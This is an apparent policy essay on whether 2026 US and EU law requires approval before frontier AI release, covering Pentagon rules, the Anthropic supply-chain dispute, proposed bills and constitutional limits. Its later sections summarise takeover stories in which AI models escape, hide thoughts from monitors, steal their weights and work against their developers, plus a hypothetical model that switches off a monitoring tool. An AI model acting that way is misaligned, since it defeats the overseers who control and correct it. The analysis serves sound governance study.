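The review also covers only weapons, and an army can use a frontier model in other ways. If a model ranks possible targets and an officer decides which to strike, the model is giving advice and the weapon may be an ordinary missile. That division of labour may not last. The Bloomberg report *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV, says an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always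 in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

### Testing in civilian agencies

Civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" uses of AI, where a system's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as who receives a disability benefit. The agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Agencies had a year to comply, and the memorandum appears to still be in force.

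An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use. The officer must find in writing that meeting them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. A waiver doesn't require an emergency. A benefits office with a large backlog could argue that months of testing would stop it from doing its job.

M-25-21 is a weaker approval requirement than the weapons directive, because the agency arranges its own tests and its own officer grants the waiver. It also excludes national security systems, where an untested model could do some of the worst damage. Because it governs how an agency uses AI, a developer can sell the same model to everyone else even if the agency has not tested it.

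### Waivers without an emergency

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy made waivers routine at the Pentagon. He provided for a board that can waive the department's internal requirements for AI, unless a statute imposes them, and called for a "wartime approach" to whatever slows the technology down. He also wanted the department able to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

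Directive 3000.09 is an internal Pentagon rule. It is unclear whether the new board could waive the senior review of a weapon, because the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary. Hegseth could settle the question by amending the directive. The review requirement therefore has the same weakness as a company's safety framework, because the organisation it binds can rewrite it. The duty to notify Congress of a waiver is more secure, because only Congress can repeal it. But if Hegseth removed the review from the directive, there would be no waiver to report.

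### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also called for contracts that let the military use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused. It would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and it did not change its position when Hegseth set his deadline in late February.

According to press reports at the time, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms. He also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is indispensable and the second that it is too dangerous to use.

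Hegseth chose the second option. He announced the decision on social media on 27 February and made it formal on 3 March. The department had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and its contractors could no longer use Claude in work for the department.

He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on the older statute, 10 USC 3252. She found that the statute requires a bad motive, that Anthropic had none, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

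On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

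The ruling depends on the meaning of "manipulate". The statute covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority used a dictionary definition of "manipulate", to control something skilfully. LawAI objects that almost every design decision would then count, including a software company's choice to stop updating an old product. It also notes that Congress passed the law with Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE in mind, because officials feared foreign governments could secretly exploit those firms. Anthropic, LawAI points out, had stated its limits openly in its contracts. The government can answer that the statute requires a significant risk and a finding that exclusion is necessary. But the court reviewed those findings deferentially, so these requirements may protect suppliers very little.

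The procedure is also disputed. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that Hegseth had announced the designation before completing the review that the statute requires, which they called "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, writes that the court had accepted that urgent national security grounds justified excluding Anthropic immediately. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse expects it to agree, because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, and the court had not ruled on the request two days later.

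Hegseth used a power meant for urgent security threats against limits that a private company had set. The exclusion put heavy pressure on Anthropic but did not remove the limits, and the Pentagon lost the use of Claude. An order under the Defense Production Act would have been a more direct way to get the model. Because Hegseth didn't use the act, no court has decided whether the government can make a developer hand over a model without its usual restrictions or train a new version without them. Such an order could put an unrestricted model into military use without a public release or a waiver of any safety approval.

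## Would the proposed US laws create a gate that can be suspended?

Only one of the main federal proposals of late 2026, the American AI Security Act, would clearly make a developer wait for a government review before releasing a frontier model. Even then, the developer could release the model if the reviewers missed their deadline. Most of the other proposals would let developers release a model but give officials or a judge the power to stop it. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

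| Proposal | Government review before release | Who could stop a release | If officials are late | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Yes, by the National Security Agency | The agency, through its recommendations | The developer may release the model | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | No | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A provisional order lapses after 45 days | None, but the secretary can end an order |
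| Senate draft | Still under negotiation in September | The government, subject to a court challenge | Not known | Not known |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | The Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | There is no review to wait for | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | No | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model stays available until the judge rules | None reported |

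### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced this bill on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again after any substantial modification. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, the developer could release the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations.

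This would be a gate, unlike the voluntary process that President Trump set up in June. The review would take 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once, to a maximum of 60, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the NSA did not respond in that time, the model would count as approved, as new drugs did under the 1938 drug law.

The review would miss some of the dangers that matter most in takeover scenarios. Its reported subjects do not include loss of control. The duty to submit a model also begins with release, so a developer could use a model internally indefinitely without submitting it.

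### How a missed deadline can let a model through

Suppose a developer submits a model to the NSA on 1 March. On 10 March hackers shut down part of the electricity grid, and the agency moves its model testers to the search for the attackers. It uses its one extension, which moves the deadline to 30 April, but the testers are still busy and make no recommendations. On 1 May the developer may lawfully release the model, even if a finished review would have shown that it could help plan the next attack on the grid.

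In this example, a release after a missed deadline would not involve a waiver. No official would have declared an emergency, compared the model's benefits with its risks or signed a decision that a court could examine. Unlike an emergency authorisation for a vaccine, the release would need no published reasons.

Officials could also miss the deadline on purpose. If the White House wanted the model in use but nobody wanted to take responsibility for approving it, someone could tell the NSA to work on something else. Several developers submitting models in the same week might also overwhelm a small team, even without an emergency.

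Congress closed this gap for drugs in 1962 by making companies wait for explicit approval. If it did the same for AI, an agency could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing, so the law would need a waiver for urgent cases. A good waiver provision would name the official who may grant it and require published reasons and an end date. A more modest change would pause the review deadline during a declared emergency, so that a crisis lengthened the review instead of ending it.

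### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its release rules are close to those of the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time of release. A large developer would also have to keep a disclosure statement on file, as in New York, but the penalty for not doing so would be $10,000 a day instead of New York's $1,000.

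The bill would regulate the content of safety frameworks more strictly than the state laws do, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. A future official might try to use this power to make companies get outside approval before each release. But *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the department's rule-making authority as "narrow", and a developer challenging such a rule in court would quote that description.

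The largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. This requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to report at least every six months and cover internal use as well as released models.

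If the verifier recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to say how it will respond, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier or refusing it access, but apparently none for rejecting its advice. A company could therefore release a model even if its verifier considered the safeguards inadequate.

The commerce secretary could stop that release with an emergency order if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The order then goes through these steps:

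1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the restriction, the secretary must by then have issued a final order with written findings.
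4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs new findings each time.

An order can cover training and internal use, so the secretary could act against a model that its developer never planned to release. Violating an order can bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation is wilful, up to ten years in prison.

An order would ban a particular model, and officials might want to lift the ban in a crisis. The bill has no waiver clause, but the secretary would hardly need one. A final order ends after 90 days if the secretary does nothing, although Congress must be told of this within a week. Ending an order early requires a written explanation. The secretary could also limit an order to particular users from the start, leaving power companies, for example, free to use the model.

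A provisional order can also end by default. If the Commerce Department is too busy to finish its findings within 45 days, the model becomes lawful again, and the secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If a federal agency wanted to use a dangerous model against hackers, the risk from its own lawful use would not be grounds for an emergency order, so no official would have to waive anything for the agency to proceed.

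The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That looks like an attempt to prevent another order like the one against Fable 5. However, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified that order by the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a later secretary could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk. The clause also covers only restrictions, so officials could still press a company to release a model.

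### The Senate draft, the kill switch and Anthropic's draft

Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and other people close to the talks. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

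The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Whether the bill created a gate would depend on these details. It would create one if a developer had to submit its model and wait before releasing it. If officials could only step in when something alarmed them, a release would remain lawful until they did.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act only after a model is in use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Companies would have to stay technically able to shut down their systems and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the department could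 then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, this revenue condition would exempt a completely new model in its first months on the market, when its developer knows least about how it behaves in use.

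Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term danger on the same scale as in the state laws (over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. All other federal agencies would lose the ability to suspend a model.

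A judge is harder to pressure than an official the president can dismiss. But the Commerce Department would have to prove its case while the model was already available or about to be, and in an emergency it could let the model through by not going to court. Anthropic also has an interest in the draft, which would have protected the company from the June 2026 order.

### Proposals for a ban

Two proposals would make release unlawful without an official having to act. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm adds that Representative Ro Khanna plans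 a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, until federal safeguards are in place.

An older bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 2938 of 2025, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with duties towards a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This would be a condition on release, but the developer would meet it by taking part in the programme and supplying information. If the bill doesn't also require a good result, a developer could comply fully, fail the evaluation and still release its model.

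A ban in a statute is harder to suspend than a deadline or an order, because Congress would normally have to change it. Its weak point would be any exception that legislators added for national security.

### Should release need a licence?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a regulator like the one for aviation. A faithful copy of aircraft certification would be a strong gate and would go further than his company's draft, which lets the developer release a model unless a judge intervenes.

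Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-funded standards body. The industry could probably pay for better engineers than a government agency can. But the body would rely on funding from the companies it judged, and its approval would be binding only if a law required it before release. Two think tanks disagree about pre-approval. Third Way, a centre-left group in Washington, argues for mandatory vetting of models, while the Center for Data Innovation, which favours light regulation of technology, opposes pre-approval.

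The main argument for a licence is that some harm can't be undone, since nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A licence would also bind every American developer. Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back dangerous models partly because careless competitors would have carried on, and a law could remove that reason. Gottheimer adds that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

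Opponents can object to the delay. Sixty days is a long time when the leading American developers are so closely matched, and Chinese developers would not have to wait. Large companies can also afford lawyers and repeated tests more easily than small ones, so the review might protect the leaders from competition. These drawbacks are real, but they seem bearable for a review that covers only a handful of models a year.

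The lack of agreed tests is a more serious problem. In June the government and Anthropic examined the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it was dangerous. A licensing office without a clear standard would either approve nearly everything or make decisions that no developer could predict. The case for a licence is therefore strongest for dangers that evaluators already know how to measure, such as help with cyberattacks, and weakest for hidden misalignment.

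### The constitutional objections

American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid people to publish something without official permission. Opponents of licensing argue that a model's code, weights or answers are speech. They can cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the government could not make a mathematician get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but its reasoning could help a developer that publishes its weights.

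Defenders reply that weights are numbers that make a machine work, and people don't read them to learn what someone thinks. Since *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), courts have allowed rules that burden speech incidentally, provided the rules serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and go no further than necessary. A test of whether a model can break into computers would fit this standard fairly well, but a test of its political answers, like China's, would almost certainly not meet it.

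Even if a model counts as speech, a licence could survive if it followed the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films because it lacked safeguards against delay. The Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and then either allow the film or go to court and prove the case against it.

*Freedman* gives Congress a constitutional reason to let a model through when the reviewers are late. It also favours Anthropic's draft, which requires the government to persuade a judge. The FRONTIER Act is more open to constitutional challenge, because courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A developer could immediately challenge the emergency powers as unconstitutional, but if an order lapsed after 45 days, a court might never decide whether the secretary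 had been right about the model.

Officials could also use licensing to punish a company they dislike. In August, a federal judge found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out over military use. Published criteria and quick access to a court would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

A private standards body raises a separate question, because Congress may not simply give an industry government power. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let the telecoms regulator rely on a private company's calculations because the regulator kept the final decision. Hassabis's body would be easier to defend in court if a federal agency could overrule it.

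### Could a state still create its own gate?

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The clause has received attention mainly for its effect on laws like California's SB 53, but it would also block new state approval requirements. The House text counts as auditing any requirement to obtain "certification" or "other approval" as a condition of release, if the requirement aims to reduce catastrophic risk. The Act would not create a federal approval requirement.

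The bill grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have ended pre-emption after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill has no such time limit. It would leave states free to enforce general laws, regulate those who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

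On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. A state could then probably require approval before release, although Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the unsettled question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

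Industry groups want a single national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging the cost of a rule for a few frontier developers.

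### After the midterm elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members take office on 3 January 2027. Any bill the old Congress has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

In early December the proposals stood as follows:

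- **American AI Security Act:** with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees since its introduction in November.
- **FRONTIER Act:** 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but no published text of the revised version.
- **Senate draft:** no public text known. John Thune and Ted Cruz, the two Republicans leading the talks, will lose their posts as majority leader and committee chair in January.
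- **AI Kill Switch Act:** with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wanted a vote before the old Congress ended.
- **Anthropic's draft:** a private document that Baker Botts described in November as early.

The Democratic majorities make some federal law on frontier models more likely, but Trump can veto it. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing under his own review process, which suggests he would resist a gate more than a reporting duty.

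Creating a gate would take time even if Congress voted quickly. The Commerce Department would first have to write the regulations for the NSA's reviews, and the FRONTIER Act's filing requirement would start only a year after the bill became law.

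## What follows for scenarios that turn on an emergency waiver?

A takeover scenario set in the United States or the EU in 2026 is legally inaccurate if it depends on a government waiving a frontier model's safety approval, because neither jurisdiction required such approval. Three well-known stories from 2025 avoid this mistake. In each, a company decides on its own to use the dangerous model, and no official waives a legal requirement.

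### What stands in the model's way in three stories

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds increasingly capable models. The scenario is meant to be predictively accurate and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, so its account of who could stop a model is partly a forecast.

In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself if it tried. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 but keeps using it for AI research. A month later it shows the model to officials, mainly to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". The story mentions no law that requires OpenBrain to show officials the model.

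Outside testers have little influence. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external deployment, so the promise doesn't cover models it uses only internally. The British learn little about those models until August 2027, when the White House gives close allies limited access to one. When OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, it gives outside evaluators a week to test it. One of them trains the model further on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. OpenBrain releases it anyway. The model resists jailbreaks, and its weights stay on the company's servers.

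In October 2027, after the press learns that a later model, Agent-4, may be working against OpenBrain, the White House expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. The story has two endings, which split at this decision.

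The committee is the closest thing to an approval requirement in *AI 2027*, but a contract created it, and Agent-4 is already at work when the members meet. They have to decide whether to stop it, and voting to continue breaks no rule. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explains the motive in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing that an arms race leads both countries "to cut corners on safety".

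A literal waiver appears later, in 2028, when the United States and China set up special economic zones where "red tape is waived" so that AI-run factories can go up faster. But the scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control, so the waiver comes too late to have caused its loss. New medicines still need FDA approval in 2028, after humans have lost control of AI, and that approval comes faster than ever but still "excruciatingly" slowly.

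Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) has a similar plot. A company called OpenEye uses its model U3 for AI research, and U3 gets around the company's controls from the inside.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a scenario that begins with a test. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to work on hard mathematical problems. Overnight, Sable's thinking changes so much that the company's monitors can no longer detect thoughts about escape. Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers a few days later, and copies on their networks begin to coordinate. Sable then steals its own weights. It also replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, which Galvanic releases to the public without noticing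 the change.

Galvanic isn't careless by industry standards. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes a passage in which the company "was diligent in training AIs to avoid escaping" and had checked its methods on earlier models. The methods fail because Sable differs from those models.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is harsher about the plot. He finds it unrealistic that Galvanic does no real safety testing and that "the world has no meaningful AI regulations in place". A year later, he is right that a company like Galvanic would have legal duties in California and the EU, but none of them would have made it wait for anyone's approval. An approval requirement might have helped, since several days passed between the overnight run and the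 release. But the reviewers would have had to catch a model that was hiding its abilities, and Sable had already fooled its developers.

The book also describes a real emergency, in which Sable engineers a virus that gives people cancer. Governments and companies devote every available processor to running Sable-mini, which designs a separate cure for each patient. This greatly expands the use of a dangerous AI, but nobody needs to waive an approval for the model because it is already on the market. In the actual United States, the cures rather than the model would need the FDA's permission.

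Three stories are a small sample, and someone may well have written one in which a president signs a waiver. The book's legal details also deserve less weight than those of *AI 2027*, because Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction. Still, in all three stories the failure happens inside a company or a body that runs one.

### Releasing a model in 48 hours

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 14 December 2026 a cyberattack shuts down payments at several large American banks. A large US developer has a new model that can find and repair the flaws the attackers are using. The developer has finished training the model but has only started testing it, and wants to offer it to the public through an API by Wednesday morning. The developer has a testing agreement with CAISI and has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the model exceeds the computing thresholds in both California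 and the EU.

| Source | What the developer has to do by Wednesday | Would it need a waiver? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a transparency report and follow its own published framework | No |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and protect the model from theft | Perhaps, if testing is inadequate, but the Act provides none |
| EU Code of Practice | Give the AI Office a Model Report, or an interim report if the full one can come later | No, but the AI Office must accept a late report |
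| CAISI agreement | Nothing that the law requires before release | No |
| Trump's June 2026 order | Nothing, though it may offer the government up to 30 days' access | No |
| The developer's own policy | Finish the tests and safeguards the policy calls for and get the required signatures | Only from the company itself |

In California, the developer can turn its test results into a transparency report in an afternoon, and nobody in the state government has to read it before the release on Wednesday. If the company's framework requires a test that takes two weeks, the company can amend the framework on Tuesday. Publishing the new text and the reasons at once would be safest, since SB 53 doesn't make clear whether an unpublished change counts. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, sixteen days after the planned release. Even after that date, the developer would need only a current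 disclosure statement on file.

The EU poses the most difficulty. Two days of testing may not be enough to satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act, which has no emergency exception. The Commission could choose not to act, but the developer couldn't rely on that and would risk a fine. The simplest solution is to release the model in the United States on Wednesday and in Europe later. If the developer wanted to release it everywhere at once, it could ask to deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. Counting from 16 December, that would move the deadline to January.

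CAISI's staff could test the model on Monday and Tuesday if the developer gave them access, but they couldn't block its release. The June order also lets the developer decide whether to take part, so a developer that declines doesn't need a waiver.

That leaves the developer's own policy, which is the most likely cause of a delay. Suppose the company had planned three weeks of testing, including ten days with an outside evaluator. On Tuesday evening, the evaluator reports that the model twice switched off a monitoring tool while repairing a server, and that it can't tell whether this was a harmless side effect of the repair. The company's leaders could meet within the hour and conclude that the safeguards were good enough. They might not have to change the policy, because under policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, they judge how much evidence is enough.

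If the Commerce Department had already restricted the model with a letter like the one about Fable 5, the developer would need a licence before foreign customers could use it. Officials could waive that requirement, but they would be lifting a restriction they had imposed themselves.

### The argument from missing gates

The example supports a general objection to emergency-waiver scenarios, which runs as follows:

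1. Waiving an approval can cause a release only if the release would otherwise have been unlawful.
2. In 2026 neither the United States nor the EU required anyone to approve a frontier model before release or internal use.
3. A waiver therefore cannot explain how a dangerous model came into use there in 2026.
4. What does explain it is the company's own decision, often an ordinary one about how long to test or whom to give access.

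The first three steps hold up well, but the fourth needs more support, because the absence of a waiver does not mean a company chose to release the model. In *AI 2027* Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, and in the Sable story the public receives a model whose weights an AI has secretly replaced. Those events depend on theft and failures of monitoring. The companies' earlier security decisions made them easier, but no executive chose them. The argument therefore shows that the waiver scene gets the cause wrong, but only suggests that the real cause is usually a company's decision.

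China is an exception to the argument. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes China's 2023 measures as "ensuring formal reviews before release" and calls them a foundation for preparing for AI emergencies. A story in which Chinese officials rush a chatbot through its filing would therefore have a basis in law. However, they would mostly be skipping checks on the chatbot's output, because the published rules don't require them to check whether a model could escape.

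### If the story takes place after a licensing law

A novelist or forecaster can reply that the story is set in 2028, after Congress has passed a licensing law. This defeats the second step of the argument, but the author then has to describe that law, because its details determine whether an emergency would lead to a waiver.

For a licence to affect the vote in *AI 2027*, the new Congress would have to pass a law and an agency would have to put it into practice within about nine months of January 2027. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to get from a discussion draft to a bill, and calls that fast for Congress. But they had only introduced the bill. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors call for immediate regulation in July 2027 to slow OpenBrain down, but the company has the president's support and the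 call comes too late.

The law would also have to require a licence for training or internal use, because OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-4 before the committee votes and a licence for release wouldn't apply. Some researchers have proposed such a requirement, but the main bills before Congress in 2026 mostly don't include one.

Even under a strict law, a developer may not need a waiver to release a model in an emergency. Under the American AI Security Act, a model could go on sale because busy reviewers had missed their deadline. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an emergency could make them adequate by raising the expected benefits. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $2 billion in benefits and $3 billion in catastrophic losses, after accounting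 for how likely each is. The safeguards fail. Then a cyberattack begins, and the verifier raises the expected benefits to $5 billion because the model could help end it. The same safeguards now pass without a waiver, even though the model is no safer.

An author can still write a waiver scene, but it needs a law with an explicit approval requirement, no automatic deadline and a clause naming who may suspend it. American vaccine law has all three features, but none of the main AI proposals of 2026 did.

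### Restraints that no law requires

A government can also relax a restraint that it had no legal power to impose. This is a better reply to the argument that there is no binding approval requirement to suspend, because such restraints did delay models in 2026. At officials' request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to a short list of partners on 26 June and to the public only on 9 July. If a large cyberattack had begun on 28 June, an official could have called OpenAI and withdrawn the request, and the public might have had the model eleven days sooner.

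That phone call would have much the same practical effect as a waiver, because government action would have held the model back and then allowed its release in an emergency. The absence of a binding approval requirement therefore doesn't mean that officials have no part in the decision. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's leaders show their models to the White House because they fear displeasing it.

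The phone call still differs from a waiver in ways that would change the story. The official doesn't need to declare an emergency or weigh the model's benefits against its risks. The call may leave no document for a court, a journalist or a congressional committee to examine afterwards. The official has also only stopped asking the company to wait, so in a faithful story the company could still say no and would have to decide whether the model was ready.

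A scenario writer could also be wrong to assume that an emergency would loosen restrictions. In the clearest case of government intervention in 2026, officials feared an attack and withdrew a model. People who fear an AI's misuse and people who want to use it for defence may sit in the same meeting, and it isn't obvious which side would win.

### Military waivers and other emergency powers

A waiver scene would be accurate for some autonomous weapons, because the deputy secretary of defense can waive the Pentagon's senior review of them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 convinces American commanders in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they put aside their discomfort about "taking humans out of the loop". *AI 2027* doesn't mention the review, but a deputy secretary signing a waiver would fit the scene well. The waiver would still not explain the takeover, because by then Agent-5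 already has nearly complete autonomy inside OpenBrain and is advising most senior officials.

Waivers may not be the main weakness of military rules either. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the way officials assess the risks of AI models for national security is "poised for a race to the bottom", and that military AI should meet the established risk thresholds for other safety-critical and defence systems. If officials loosen those thresholds, a risky system can pass its review in the normal way. Suppose a targeting system misidentifies one vehicle in 200. If the limit is one in 1,000, it fails, and someone must sign a waiver to use it. If officials have already loosened the limit to one in 100, it passes and there is no waiver to report to Congress.

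Emergency powers can also affect duties other than approval. If a governor suspended California's reporting rules, that wouldn't lift any approval requirement, but the public and the state would know less about a company's models. That could matter a great deal, because people outside the company can't ask anyone to act on a warning sign they never learn of. In *AI 2027*, for example, the White House sets up the Oversight Committee only after a whistleblower leaks a memo to the press.

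Some emergency powers would give a developer resources it lacks. In the scenario AI 2027, the White House draws up a plan in August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from OpenBrain's weaker competitors and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. With that increase, a company that already has a dangerous model could train its successor much faster. Such an order would probably change the course of events more than waiving any rule in force in 2026, so a scenario about emergency powers would do better to start from an order of this kind.

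### A scenario that fits the 2026 rules

A scenario consistent with the law of December 2026 would begin before the emergency. The developer has been using its new model internally for months to write code and run experiments, without any official approving or refusing it. It has sent California quarterly summaries of the risks. Its staff have seen some odd behaviour and fixed the cases they found.

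Then the cyberattack begins. Bank executives who have heard about the model ask for it, and someone at the White House tells the company the government would be grateful for its help. The company cancels most of the remaining tests. An outside evaluator gets two days instead of ten and reports the incidents with the monitoring tool. A safety researcher writes a memo asking for another week. The chief executive points out that hospitals can't pay their suppliers and that a competitor is about to offer a similar model. After a short meeting the company goes ahead, and its lawyers publish a transparency report that correctly lists the tests it finished.

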